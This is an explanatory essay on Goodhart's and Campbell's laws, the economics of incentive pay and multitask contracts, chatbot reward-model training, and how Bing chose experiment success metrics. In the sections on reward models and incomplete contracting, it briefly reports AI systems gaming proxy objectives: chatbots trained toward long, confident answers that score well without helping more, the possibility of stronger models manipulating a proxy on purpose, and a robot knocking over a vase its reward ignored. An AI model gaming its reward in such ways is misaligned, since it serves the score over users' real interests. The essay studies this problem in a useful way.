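# Single metrics and multi-signal feedback: objectives that stay responsive to user preferences

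## What an objective measures and what it leaves out

Many organisations and computer systems work towards a number that stands in for something people want. Schools try to raise test scores, website operators try to increase the time visitors spend on their sites, and developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. Such a number can keep rising after people have stopped benefiting. Economists, software engineers and AI researchers have all encountered this problem, and a common remedy is to respond to more kinds of feedback, such as ratings, surveys, complaints and expert checks. Whether this works depends largely on how they use the feedback.

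In a simple example, a software company wants its help desk to solve customers' problems. Each customer message opens a ticket, and a worker closes it when the matter is over. The company can't easily observe whether problems are solved, so it counts closed tickets and starts paying staff two dollars for each. A real fix takes about twenty minutes, while sending a link to the manual and closing the ticket takes two. In an hour, a conscientious worker closes three tickets and earns six dollars, while a colleague who sends links closes thirty and earns sixty. Most of the colleague's thirty customers still have their problem.

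An objective is what a system's owners build, train or pay it to achieve, usually a quantity to maximise. Here the pay rule makes the number of closed tickets the objective. That number is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A signal is any observation that carries information about what users want, such as a reopened ticket, a survey answer or an angry email. Scalarisation means combining several signals into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest. A company puts a little pressure on the ticket count by printing it in a monthly newsletter, and a lot by paying staff per ticket.

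### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation, and tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart gave the original version of what is now called Goodhart's law, which is that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it as a means of control.

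In his own recollection, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant the line as a joke and had only "limited empirical observation" behind it. He names other things that could have upset the figures, including the oil shock of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Some later evidence points the same way. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes Andersen's (1985) comparison of several developed economies. Andersen found that in each one the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted measures, a difference that an oil shock would not obviously explain.

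The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities and follows a similar line by Keith Hoskin. On the help desk, Strathern's version describes how the manager loses information. Before the pay rule, she could use the ticket count to see roughly who was solving the most problems, but afterwards it mostly reflects who sends the most links.

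Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had made a stronger claim slightly earlier, in a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that he presented at a conference in May 1974. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his examples came from Jerome Skolnick, who found that where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more old burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of them were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

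### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break, which neither law explains. Its basic model has a true goal G, a metric M, and a regulator who can act only on M and accepts whatever scores at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the selection pressure on M. On the help desk, G is the number of problems a worker solves in a week, M is the number of tickets the worker closes, and the regulator is a manager who promotes people whose M is at least c.

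Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. The metric equals the goal plus an error, so a very high score is usually part merit and part luck. Suppose that luck on the help desk, such as getting easy tickets or customers who solve their own problems, varies between workers as much as real problem-solving does, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. Then a worker who closed 20 more tickets than average has, in expectation, solved only 10 more problems than average. Promoting her is still sensible, but it turns out less well than her count suggested. The central banks may have had the same problem, because the measure that had looked steadiest was probably steady partly by luck.

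Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, though *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to correct, because someone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount high scores. A forum reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that a law about things going unexpectedly wrong should not cover ordinary error of this sort. The objection is fair for mild errors but has less force when the metric is occasionally off by a huge amount. If one worker in a hundred closes a thousand tickets a week with a script and reads none of them, a manager who promotes whoever closes the most tickets will promote that worker. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal.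 They prove that which law holds depends on the tails of the error distribution.

Extremal Goodhart arises when high scores lie outside the range where the relationship between the metric and the goal was observed. Between 15 and 25 tickets a day, faster workers may well be better workers. But workers can only reach 200 a day by not reading the tickets. More data from the ordinary range would not have revealed this. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to using a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

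In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose the manager sets the software to close every ticket after two days of silence. Closures jump, but no more problems get solved than before. Tickets used to close because problems were solved, but now the software closes them either way. This would happen even if she understood the old statistics perfectly.

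Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A worker paid two dollars a ticket can split one customer's problem into three tickets and close them all, or leave a fault half repaired so that the customer writes again next week. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effects" for cases in which the regulator's own incentive causes the behaviour. The name comes from a story, which they call "supposedly" historical, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Economists have a formal theory of incentive pay that deals with such responses.

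The mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies, so adding a signal can help more with one than with another. A phone call to a random sample of customers is a second measurement with its own errors, so it helps the manager tell skill from luck. It helps less against a worker who knows about the calls and asks his customers to say something nice.

### Where a chatbot's objective comes from

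If the company puts a chatbot on the help desk, the chatbot's objective comes from a training process. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method of the same name. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving higher scores to the answers people would choose. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started as. Training maximises r − β·KL, where r is the average score from the reward model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

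The reward model's score is a proxy for the judgement of the people who made the comparisons, and their judgement, given in a controlled setting, is itself a proxy for what actual users want. OpenAI describes the reward model's predictions as a "proxy objective" and notes that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters. Lambert describes the resulting problem as over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving the proxy score while performance on the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse. His examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful.

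Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms also apply to reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a hypothetical example of the causal mechanism, in which informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training against it will produce longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

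### Four questions inside one

The question of whether a system should follow one metric or many signals usually combines four questions: what the system measures, how it combines the measurements, how hard it optimises the result, and who can revise this setup and when. Changing one of these does not change the other three.

Adding signals to an objective fixes only some of the ways a proxy can fail. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) lists several kinds of proxy. One kind omits things that matter, as a ticket count omits courtesy, and there are proofs about how bad the results of optimizing such a proxy can be. Another includes everything that matters but weighs it wrongly. A third tracks something else that tends to go along with what matters. Extra measurements fill in omissions, but they don't correct wrong weights, and each one adds another weight that could be wrong.

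A weighted sum is the most familiar way to combine the measurements, but there are others. The company could set a guardrail, a limit on one measure that applies whatever the main score is. For example, it could pay no bonuses if more than five per cent of tickets reopen. It could also leave the measures uncombined. Workers then have to judge for themselves whether more effort on one criterion is worth a loss on another, as Ridgway wrote in 1956 in a passage that appears in *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements*. None of these methods is safe in itself. James R. Martin, a professor emeritus at the University of South Florida, summarises Ridgway's article as a set of cases in which single, multiple and composite measures all had undesirable consequences for the organisation as a whole.

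Optimisation pressure can sometimes be quantified. The simplest way to optimise a chatbot's answers is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by the same KL distance that appears in the training penalty. For best-of-n, this distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for the best of 4 answers and 3.2 for the best of 64. A manager who used to promote the top scorer of 4 workers and now promotes the top scorer of 64 has raised the pressure by the same amount without changing the metric.

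That leaves revision, which is easy to overlook because a formula with many terms looks flexible. Suppose the help desk replaces the plain ticket count with ten measures. A worker gets 1 point for each closed ticket, 5 for each top rating from a customer, and minus 3 for each ticket that a customer reopens. The other seven measures cover things like spelling and reply time, and we can assume they stay the same whatever she does. With an hour left on her shift, she can take on one hard problem. She will close one ticket and has an even chance of a top rating, so she can expect 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points. Or she can send eight stock replies. One customer reopens the ticket, the other seven give up, and she gets 8 − 3 = 5 points. The stock replies will keep scoring higher until somebody changes the weights. At minus 6 for a reopened ticket, they would bring only 2 points, and the hard problem would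 be the better use of her hour.

Ten measures with fixed weights are therefore still one fixed target. The formula ranks every possible week's work in advance, and staff have unlimited time to find where its ranking would differ from the customers'. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric for convenience and remark in a note that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics". The ten-measure score still prevents many easy tricks that the ticket count allows. Manheim (2020) explains in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience predicts basketball ability better than height alone, but is still only a partial solution without a clear account of what causes that ability. Campbell shared the common assumption that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but noted that Ridgway doubted it.

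A help desk might pay its staff on one measure at a time but review that measure every week. Each Friday, the manager reads twenty randomly chosen closed tickets, phones some of the customers, and decides what will count next week. She first pays for closed tickets and discovers that staff are sending stock replies. The next week she pays for fixes that the customer confirms. Staff begin to avoid hard cases, so the week after that she pays for clearing the oldest tickets. Although she uses only one measure at a time, a complaint on Thursday can change what staff work towards on Monday. A system is responsive in this sense when its behaviour changes because users' wishes change or because users object. Manheim recommends related tactics, such as choosing the metric after people have done the work, picking it at random, or keeping it secret.

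Weekly revision has drawbacks too. Manheim's criteria for a good metric include simplicity, fairness and trust, and a pay rule that changes every Monday makes all three harder to meet. The manager may also judge badly, or staff may learn to please her instead of the customers. If she reads only the ticket count on Fridays, she has no way to find out about the stock replies and no reason to change anything. Handing the revision to a formula doesn't help much either. A company could have software reset the ten weights each week to whatever best predicts contract renewals, but renewals would then be the fixed target, and a customer who renews only because switching is too much trouble would count as satisfied.

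## Paying people by measured results

The company's payment of two dollars for each closed ticket is a simple employment contract. Economists model such contracts as a principal, such as an employer, paying an agent, such as a worker, whose effort the employer cannot observe. The early theory dealt mostly with luck. Paying by results encourages effort, but it also makes wages depend partly on chance, which most people dislike. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the standard formula for a worker who earns a salary plus b times output. The best b is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If all three equal 1, the worker should keep half of any extra output.

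"Output" in this formula means everything the employer cares about apart from wages, so the theory assumed away the trouble with tickets. Gibbons admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic model could not express the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr had collected examples from soldiers, doctors, professors and orphanage directors. He particularly blamed managers for looking for simple standards they can count and for putting too much emphasis on the parts of a job that are easy to see.

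Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give examples from business. The food company Heinz gave division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, after California officials had prepared to close its repair business statewide.

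Paying by results can also work well. Gibbons cites Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens, where output rose after the firm switched from salaries to piece rates, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted faster workers. But few jobs are as narrow or easy to check. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the schemes that Kerr mocked, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

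### When an extra signal is worth using

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when an employer who already pays by results should also base pay on something else. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner can't watch him work, so she pays him according to the running time. In a numerical version of the example, the best such contract gets half the effort she would ask for if she could see it. She could get more effort by making his pay rise more steeply with running time, but he would then carry more risk, and she would have to compensate him for it.

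Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part that the repairman doesn't look after. If the owner can find out which part failed, she can write a better contract that pays him more for the same running time when the other part caused the failure. He has no control over that part, but knowing whether it failed helps her judge his effort from the running time.

Holmström proved a general version of this, now known as the informativeness principle. Call the result x, the extra signal y and the effort a. Using y can make both parties better off if and only if y contains information about a that x does not. The signal y has no value exactly when the joint probability of x and y factors into g(x, y)·h(x, a), so that effort affects only the factor without y. A help-desk manager who pays by ticket count can therefore benefit from also using what customers tell her on the phone, and even how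 many tickets came in that week, but not from adding a coin toss.

The signal can be useful even if it is very noisy, although noise makes a worker's pay less predictable. If the manager puts a small weight w on a noisy signal that is independent of the result, the incentive grows in proportion to w, while the variance added to the worker's pay grows with w². At a weight of 0.01, the added variance is tiny. The manager also doesn't have to collect the signal every time. Holmström points out that an employer can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random.

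*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that the principle is reputed to be the most robust result in this field. Researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts ignore. The same paper aims to do without a mathematical assumption in the original proof. Holmström had acknowledged that he needed the worker to have a single best response to the contract and could not show that this held in general. His result also assumes that the signal is free, does not establish how much it is worth, and may fail if the employer uses only simple pay formulas.

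A more important limitation for the help desk is that Holmström's worker chooses only how hard to work. The model therefore leaves out the trouble Kerr's managers had with what people were working on.

### Baker's model of a distorted measure

George Baker addresses this second problem in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), which describes a performance measure by how far it distorts effort and how much risk it brings. Gibbons gives a simple version that leaves out risk.

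Suppose a help-desk worker puts effort a₁ into fixing faults and effort a₂ into checking with customers that the fixes worked. The company gains f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. Her score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and she earns a salary plus b times the score. Her effort costs her ½(a₁² + a₂²). She raises each effort until a little more would cost her as much as it pays, which happens at a = b·g. The surplus is the company's gain minus the cost of her effort, and the salary only divides it between them. The surplus is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where |g|² = g₁² + g₂².

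If both tasks matter equally, f = (1, 1), and the ideal is one unit of effort on each. The table compares this with the effort that several pay schemes produce.

| Score the company pays on | Pay rate b | Effort on the two tasks | Company's gain | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only, g = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate scores for each task | 1 each | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
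| g = (2, −1) | 0.2 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| g = (2, −1) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Both tasks, badly weighted, g = (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Both tasks, badly weighted, g = (1, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A score that ignores the second task gets half of the ideal surplus, and a second signal restores the rest. The score g = (2, −1) is worse because it penalizes that task. It might be a count of closed tickets with a deduction for each one that a customer reopens. Checking on customers uncovers failed fixes, so it lowers the worker's score. She can raise the score through negative effort, which here means making it harder for customers to write back. The company does best to tie very little pay to this score. At full strength, the company still gains something from her work, but less than the burden of that work on her.

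Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, builds on Baker to show that the best achievable share of the ideal surplus is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. This share is a half for (1, 0), where the angle is 45 degrees, and a tenth for (2, −1), where it is about 72 degrees.

A measure can correlate well with the goal, which is how people often judge it, and still create the wrong incentives. A high correlation in past data may come entirely from things that nobody in the company controls. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which may correlate well because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager who is paid on them will neglect the long run.

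Putting risk back into the model makes it clearer which extra signals help. In Budde's formula, the surplus is the ideal multiplied by the squared cosine and by 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²). For the score that covers only the first task, with r and σ² both equal to 1, the surplus is 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25. If the company averages a hundred independent measurements of that task, σ² falls to 0.01 and the surplus rises to 0.495, which is almost the most this kind of signal can achieve. If it instead keeps the one noisy measurement and adds an equally noisy one of the second task, the surplus is 0.5, slightly more than it gets from ninety-nine further measurements of the first.

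The last two rows of the table show the effect of badly chosen weights. The company measures both tasks but counts the second three times as heavily as the first, and at full pay it does worse than if it had not measured the second task. Reducing the overall rate to 0.4 recovers most of the loss. Weights that were right can also become wrong. Suppose the company has settled on equal weights, and then its customers start doing their own checking, so that f changes from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The worker still puts one unit of effort into each task, which produces a surplus of 1, when the best possible surplus is now 2. Measuring either task more would not fix this, because the company already measures both.

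### When the best bonus is zero

In Baker's simple version, effort on one task doesn't make the other any harder, so the company should pay the full rate for the first task even when it can't measure the second. In most jobs, though, time spent on one task leaves less for the others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built their model around this competition for attention.

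Holmström and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drop things like curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Holmström and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

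Their clearest case is a contractor who is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but can't measure his care or the quality of his advice. For a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly work, say, eight hours a day and divide them however the owner asks. Suppose the value of a day's work is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. With four hours on each, the value is 16. Now the owner offers him a bonus for speed. Because he doesn't mind how he divides his time, even a very small bonus makes him spend all of it on speed, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus makes him work longer hours, but the value stays at zero because he still spends none of them on care. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

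This case is extreme because it assumes that a job done without any care is worthless and that the contractor is indifferent between tasks. The paper also gives a formula for less extreme cases. If both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, the measure of the first has no noise, and nobody can measure the second, then the best bonus on the first is 1 − k, where k is the effort that leaves the second task for each unit the bonus draws into the first. The best bonus is therefore 1 if the tasks don't compete, a half if half a unit leaves, and zero if a whole unit leaves. If work on the first task makes the second easier, k is negative and the best bonus is above 1. For example, a teacher who prepares a good lesson on basic skills may find it easier to teach reasoning as well.

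So an employer can get conflicting advice from the economics. Holmström's earlier result implies that she should use any informative signal she can get, while the multitask model implies that she should pay weakly, or not at all, for a task she measures well if it competes with one she can't measure. She can follow both when the new signal covers the neglected task. But when she gets a less noisy measure of a task she already rewards, the older theory implies that she should pay a higher rate for it, which would pull more attention away from everything else.

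Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a manager can also change the jobs themselves. In their model, it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. For example, a help desk could pay one group per ticket for password resets and give a second group a salary to work on difficult faults. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes his career as a move from models of pay alone to models in which firms rely heavily on non-financial tools.

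The theory fits some patterns in real contracts. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive at all. A franchisee who neglects the outlet's reputation loses money when he sells the outlet, so the chain can safely give him strong short-term incentives. A salaried manager lacks this reason to protect the outlet's reputation. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of the field, predicts more broadly that firms will seldom use explicit pay formulas for complex jobs. These patterns are only indirect evidence, since firms may have other reasons for avoiding bonuses.

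### Leaving part of the pay to judgement

A supervisor can often see things that a pay formula leaves out. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, was famous for its piece rates, but Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A worker who produced more by refusing to help anyone would lose some of that bonus.

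A subjective bonus depends on trust, because a court can't check whether someone was cooperative. After a good year, the firm can save money by claiming that the worker did badly. Baker and colleagues assume that the firm will keep its promise only if its reputation is worth more than the bonus. If being trustworthy brings the firm $500 a year from a worker and it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, its reputation with that worker is worth $5,000, so a promised bonus of $8,000 isn't credible. Better objective measures can undermine these arrangements. When a formula based on those measures works nearly as well as the arrangement based on trust, the firm has less to lose by breaking its word, and in their model subjective bonuses can then become impossible to sustain. In other circumstances, a better formula makes the relationship more valuable, and the firm can promise larger subjective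 bonuses.

The same paper considers using judgement to decide, after the work is done, how much weight to give an objective measure. It starts from Baker's earlier model (1992), in which the measure is right on average but too high on some days and too low on others. For example, an hour of useful work on a help desk might close twice as many tickets as it should on half of all days, because everyone has the same simple fault, and none on the other half. The worker knows in the morning which kind of day it is. The best fixed bonus is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of this factor (2 or 0). Here v is 1, so the bonus should be half of what it would be with an accurate measure. At the full rate, she works too hard on the easy days and not at all on the others. A supervisor who can tell the days apart afterwards can partly correct for this by paying less per ticket on the easy days. The worker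 then has an explicit agreement about what the company counts, but only an informal understanding of how much it will pay for each ticket.

This is close to what the help-desk manager does on Fridays, and it leaves room for favouritism. A supervisor could use the same discretion to reward friends, and a worker who suspects this has less reason to be courteous. Baker and colleagues left this bias, and the possible remedy of using several evaluators, for later work. Their first model therefore shows how judgement can account for what a formula misses when the evaluator is honest about performance and the only doubt is whether the firm will pay as promised.

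### Doctors and factory workers

In 2004 the British government introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied about a quarter of family doctors' income to their results. It began with 146 indicators, many of them for chronic conditions, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was below a set level. Practices earned points on each indicator and money for each point, so the scheme was a weighted sum of many measures.

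Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, studied 42 clinical activities in 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. The scheme paid for 23 of these activities and not for the other 19. The researchers projected the trends from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared them with what doctors did in the scheme's first three years. In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 paid activities. It then levelled off, and by 2006–07 only 14 of them were still above their projected trends. The unpaid activities showed no overall change at first, but by the third year they had fallen below their projected level.

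The shortfall was small and was measured against a projection. Nearly every practice joined the scheme at once, so there was no good comparison group, and improvement in unpaid care might have slowed anyway. But the result is what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict if the two kinds of care competed moderately for doctors' time. Even 146 indicators had not covered the whole job. Adding the 19 neglected activities would presumably have helped those 19, but it would also have made the formula longer and created new competition with whatever it still left out.

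*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka, 2013) gives firmer evidence of cause and effect, from an experiment in Chinese factories. The researchers offered workers a bonus for producing more and hired inspectors to check the quality of their work without their knowledge. The study has more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Among workers normally paid a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Among those already on piece rates, quantity rose only a little and quality didn't noticeably change.

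According to the researchers, workers in the second group already had a reason to produce as much as they could, so a further reward for quantity changed little. The flat-wage workers had more attention to shift toward quantity. This suggests that a firm will learn little about the downsides of its incentives by slightly increasing an existing bonus, and may learn much more by introducing one where there was none.

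### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of this theory applies quite directly to trained systems. Baker's worker maximises b times a score, minus a penalty for moving away from zero effort. Chatbot training likewise subtracts a penalty, β·KL, for moving away from the starting model. A large β therefore has much the same effect as a small b, and both are sensible precautions because the score may point partly in the wrong direction.

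The economic problem assumes an employee who wants money and rest, dislikes risk, and may quit. Designers don't have to pay a chatbot for its effort or insure it against bad luck, so half of the classic trade-off disappears. But training on the score can change what the system tends to do in general. Employers mostly don't have this problem, because a bonus normally changes only what an employee does for the money.

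A fixed wage also works for Holmström and Milgrom's contractor only because he is already willing to do a decent job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019), examines what people bring to a contract beyond its written terms. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, and nearly all real ones are. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because he knows that the employer would object and that law and custom supply terms nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI builders need to find ways for a system to draw on such norms, because no one can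 write a complete reward function any more than a complete contract.

The contrast is less sharp for a chatbot than for their robot, because a language model trained on a great deal of human writing has been exposed to many of these unwritten rules and will often apply them without being told to. It may stop doing so after heavy training on a score that omits them. The flat-wage workers in the Chinese factories give some reason for concern, since they presumably also knew what good work looked like.

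## Bing's search experiments and the choice of a success measure

Companies that run large websites often test a change on some users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one, and analysts compare how the two groups behave. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. At that scale a company needs a standard measure of success, and a poor one can distort thousands of decisions.

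*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a success.

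Users who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the query count. They also clicked on more advertisements, which now looked relevant next to the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere. Having two signals didn't help, because the poor results raised both queries and revenue. Any weighted sum of the two with positive weights would have scored the bug as an improvement.

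### Splitting the query count

Bing's share of searches is its own distinct queries in a month divided by those on all search engines. An experiment can measure only Bing's own queries, which Kohavi and colleagues split into a product:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge which version is better, because the experimenters set the size of each group. The remaining measures are sessions per user and queries per session, which can move in opposite directions.

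Suppose users average 10 sessions a month and 2.0 queries per session, for a total of 20 queries a month. Then the search results get worse, and users average 9.8 sessions and 2.3 queries per session. The total rises to about 22.5 queries, an increase of almost 13 per cent, even though people come back less often and have to work harder when they do.

The team preferred sessions per user because satisfied users return more often. Queries per session is harder to interpret because a fall may mean that people are finding answers faster or that they are giving up. The team therefore wanted it to fall only if users still completed their tasks. Counting tasks would have been better than counting sessions, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

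Sessions per user, Bing's preferred measure, has its own weakness because it responds slowly. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in early 2011 in which Microsoft made Bing's results worse on purpose. For 47 days, about half of the 2.2 million users in the experiment got an older and less accurate ranking algorithm. Queries per session rose by over 2 per cent on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days, so an analyst who stopped then would have seen no warning in that measure. It then started to fall, but the fall became statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance, only after almost two weeks.

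Other signals showed the problem earlier. The researchers counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. The success rate dropped as soon as the ranking got worse. They also followed about 5,000 users who first saw badly degraded results after the third week. These users' daily sessions fell by about 5 per cent within days and by as much as 20 per cent later. More of their remaining searches were simple ones for a particular website, which suggests they no longer trusted Bing with harder questions.

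Sessions per user is also noisy. Running an experiment for longer normally gives a more precise estimate, because more users join. But Kohavi and colleagues found that the number of sessions also varied more between users over time, which cancelled most of this gain. To detect a small effect, Bing had to put more users into the experiment each day, and it had a limited number of users to share among its experiments.

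### Overall evaluation criteria and guardrails

Engineers call the measure they use to judge an experiment an overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. It may be a single observation or a weighted combination of several. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later textbook, Bing's OEC weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other components.

In the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes how this worked for a new title layout. A few hours into the test, suspiciously high revenue triggered an alert, which usually indicates a serious bug. This time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Bing could not have distinguished this layout from the earlier bug by looking at revenue alone.

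In a weighted sum, a big enough gain on one measure can offset a loss on any other. A guardrail, such as the help desk's cap on reopened tickets, prevents this for the measure it covers. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which concerns minimum prices for online advertising, writes a guardrail as Gₖ ≥ −τₖ, where Gₖ is the change in measure k and τₖ is the largest fall the company will tolerate. One of its guardrails protects advertisers by requiring clicks + 10 × conversions (sales or other results the advertiser wants) to stay at or above 97 per cent of its current value.

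Suppose advertisers now get 1,000 clicks and 100 conversions, for a value of 2,000. The guardrail blocks any policy that brings the value below 1,940. A policy that produces 1,300 clicks and 70 conversions also scores 2,000, so it passes even though advertisers lose 30 per cent of their conversions. This guardrail is itself a weighted sum, so it protects the total but not each part.

Someone also has to choose the limits. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a central review board, which would use absolute limits for things like server errors and could weigh losses on other measures against each other. The company would have to state in advance how much expected harm it will accept in return for launching features faster. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments on recommendation algorithms. The system blocks a change that causes severe deterioration and sends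 one that causes a moderate problem to a person for review.

### Predicting effects that take months

Most companies care about what users will do over many months, but typical experiments last between three days and three months. Analysts therefore look for surrogates, short-term measures that predict the long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates, using historical data to choose the weights.

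One of their examples is a school experiment on how smaller classes affect graduation years later. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records of other pupils, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

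The method rests on three assumptions. Assignment to small classes must be as good as random, once the analyst has adjusted for known differences between pupils. Class size must affect graduation only through the two test scores. And pupils with given scores must be as likely to graduate in the experiment as in the older records. The second assumption is often the hardest to defend, since smaller classes may also improve social skills that the tests don't measure. Analysts can't test it with these two sets of data, because neither contains both class size and graduation.

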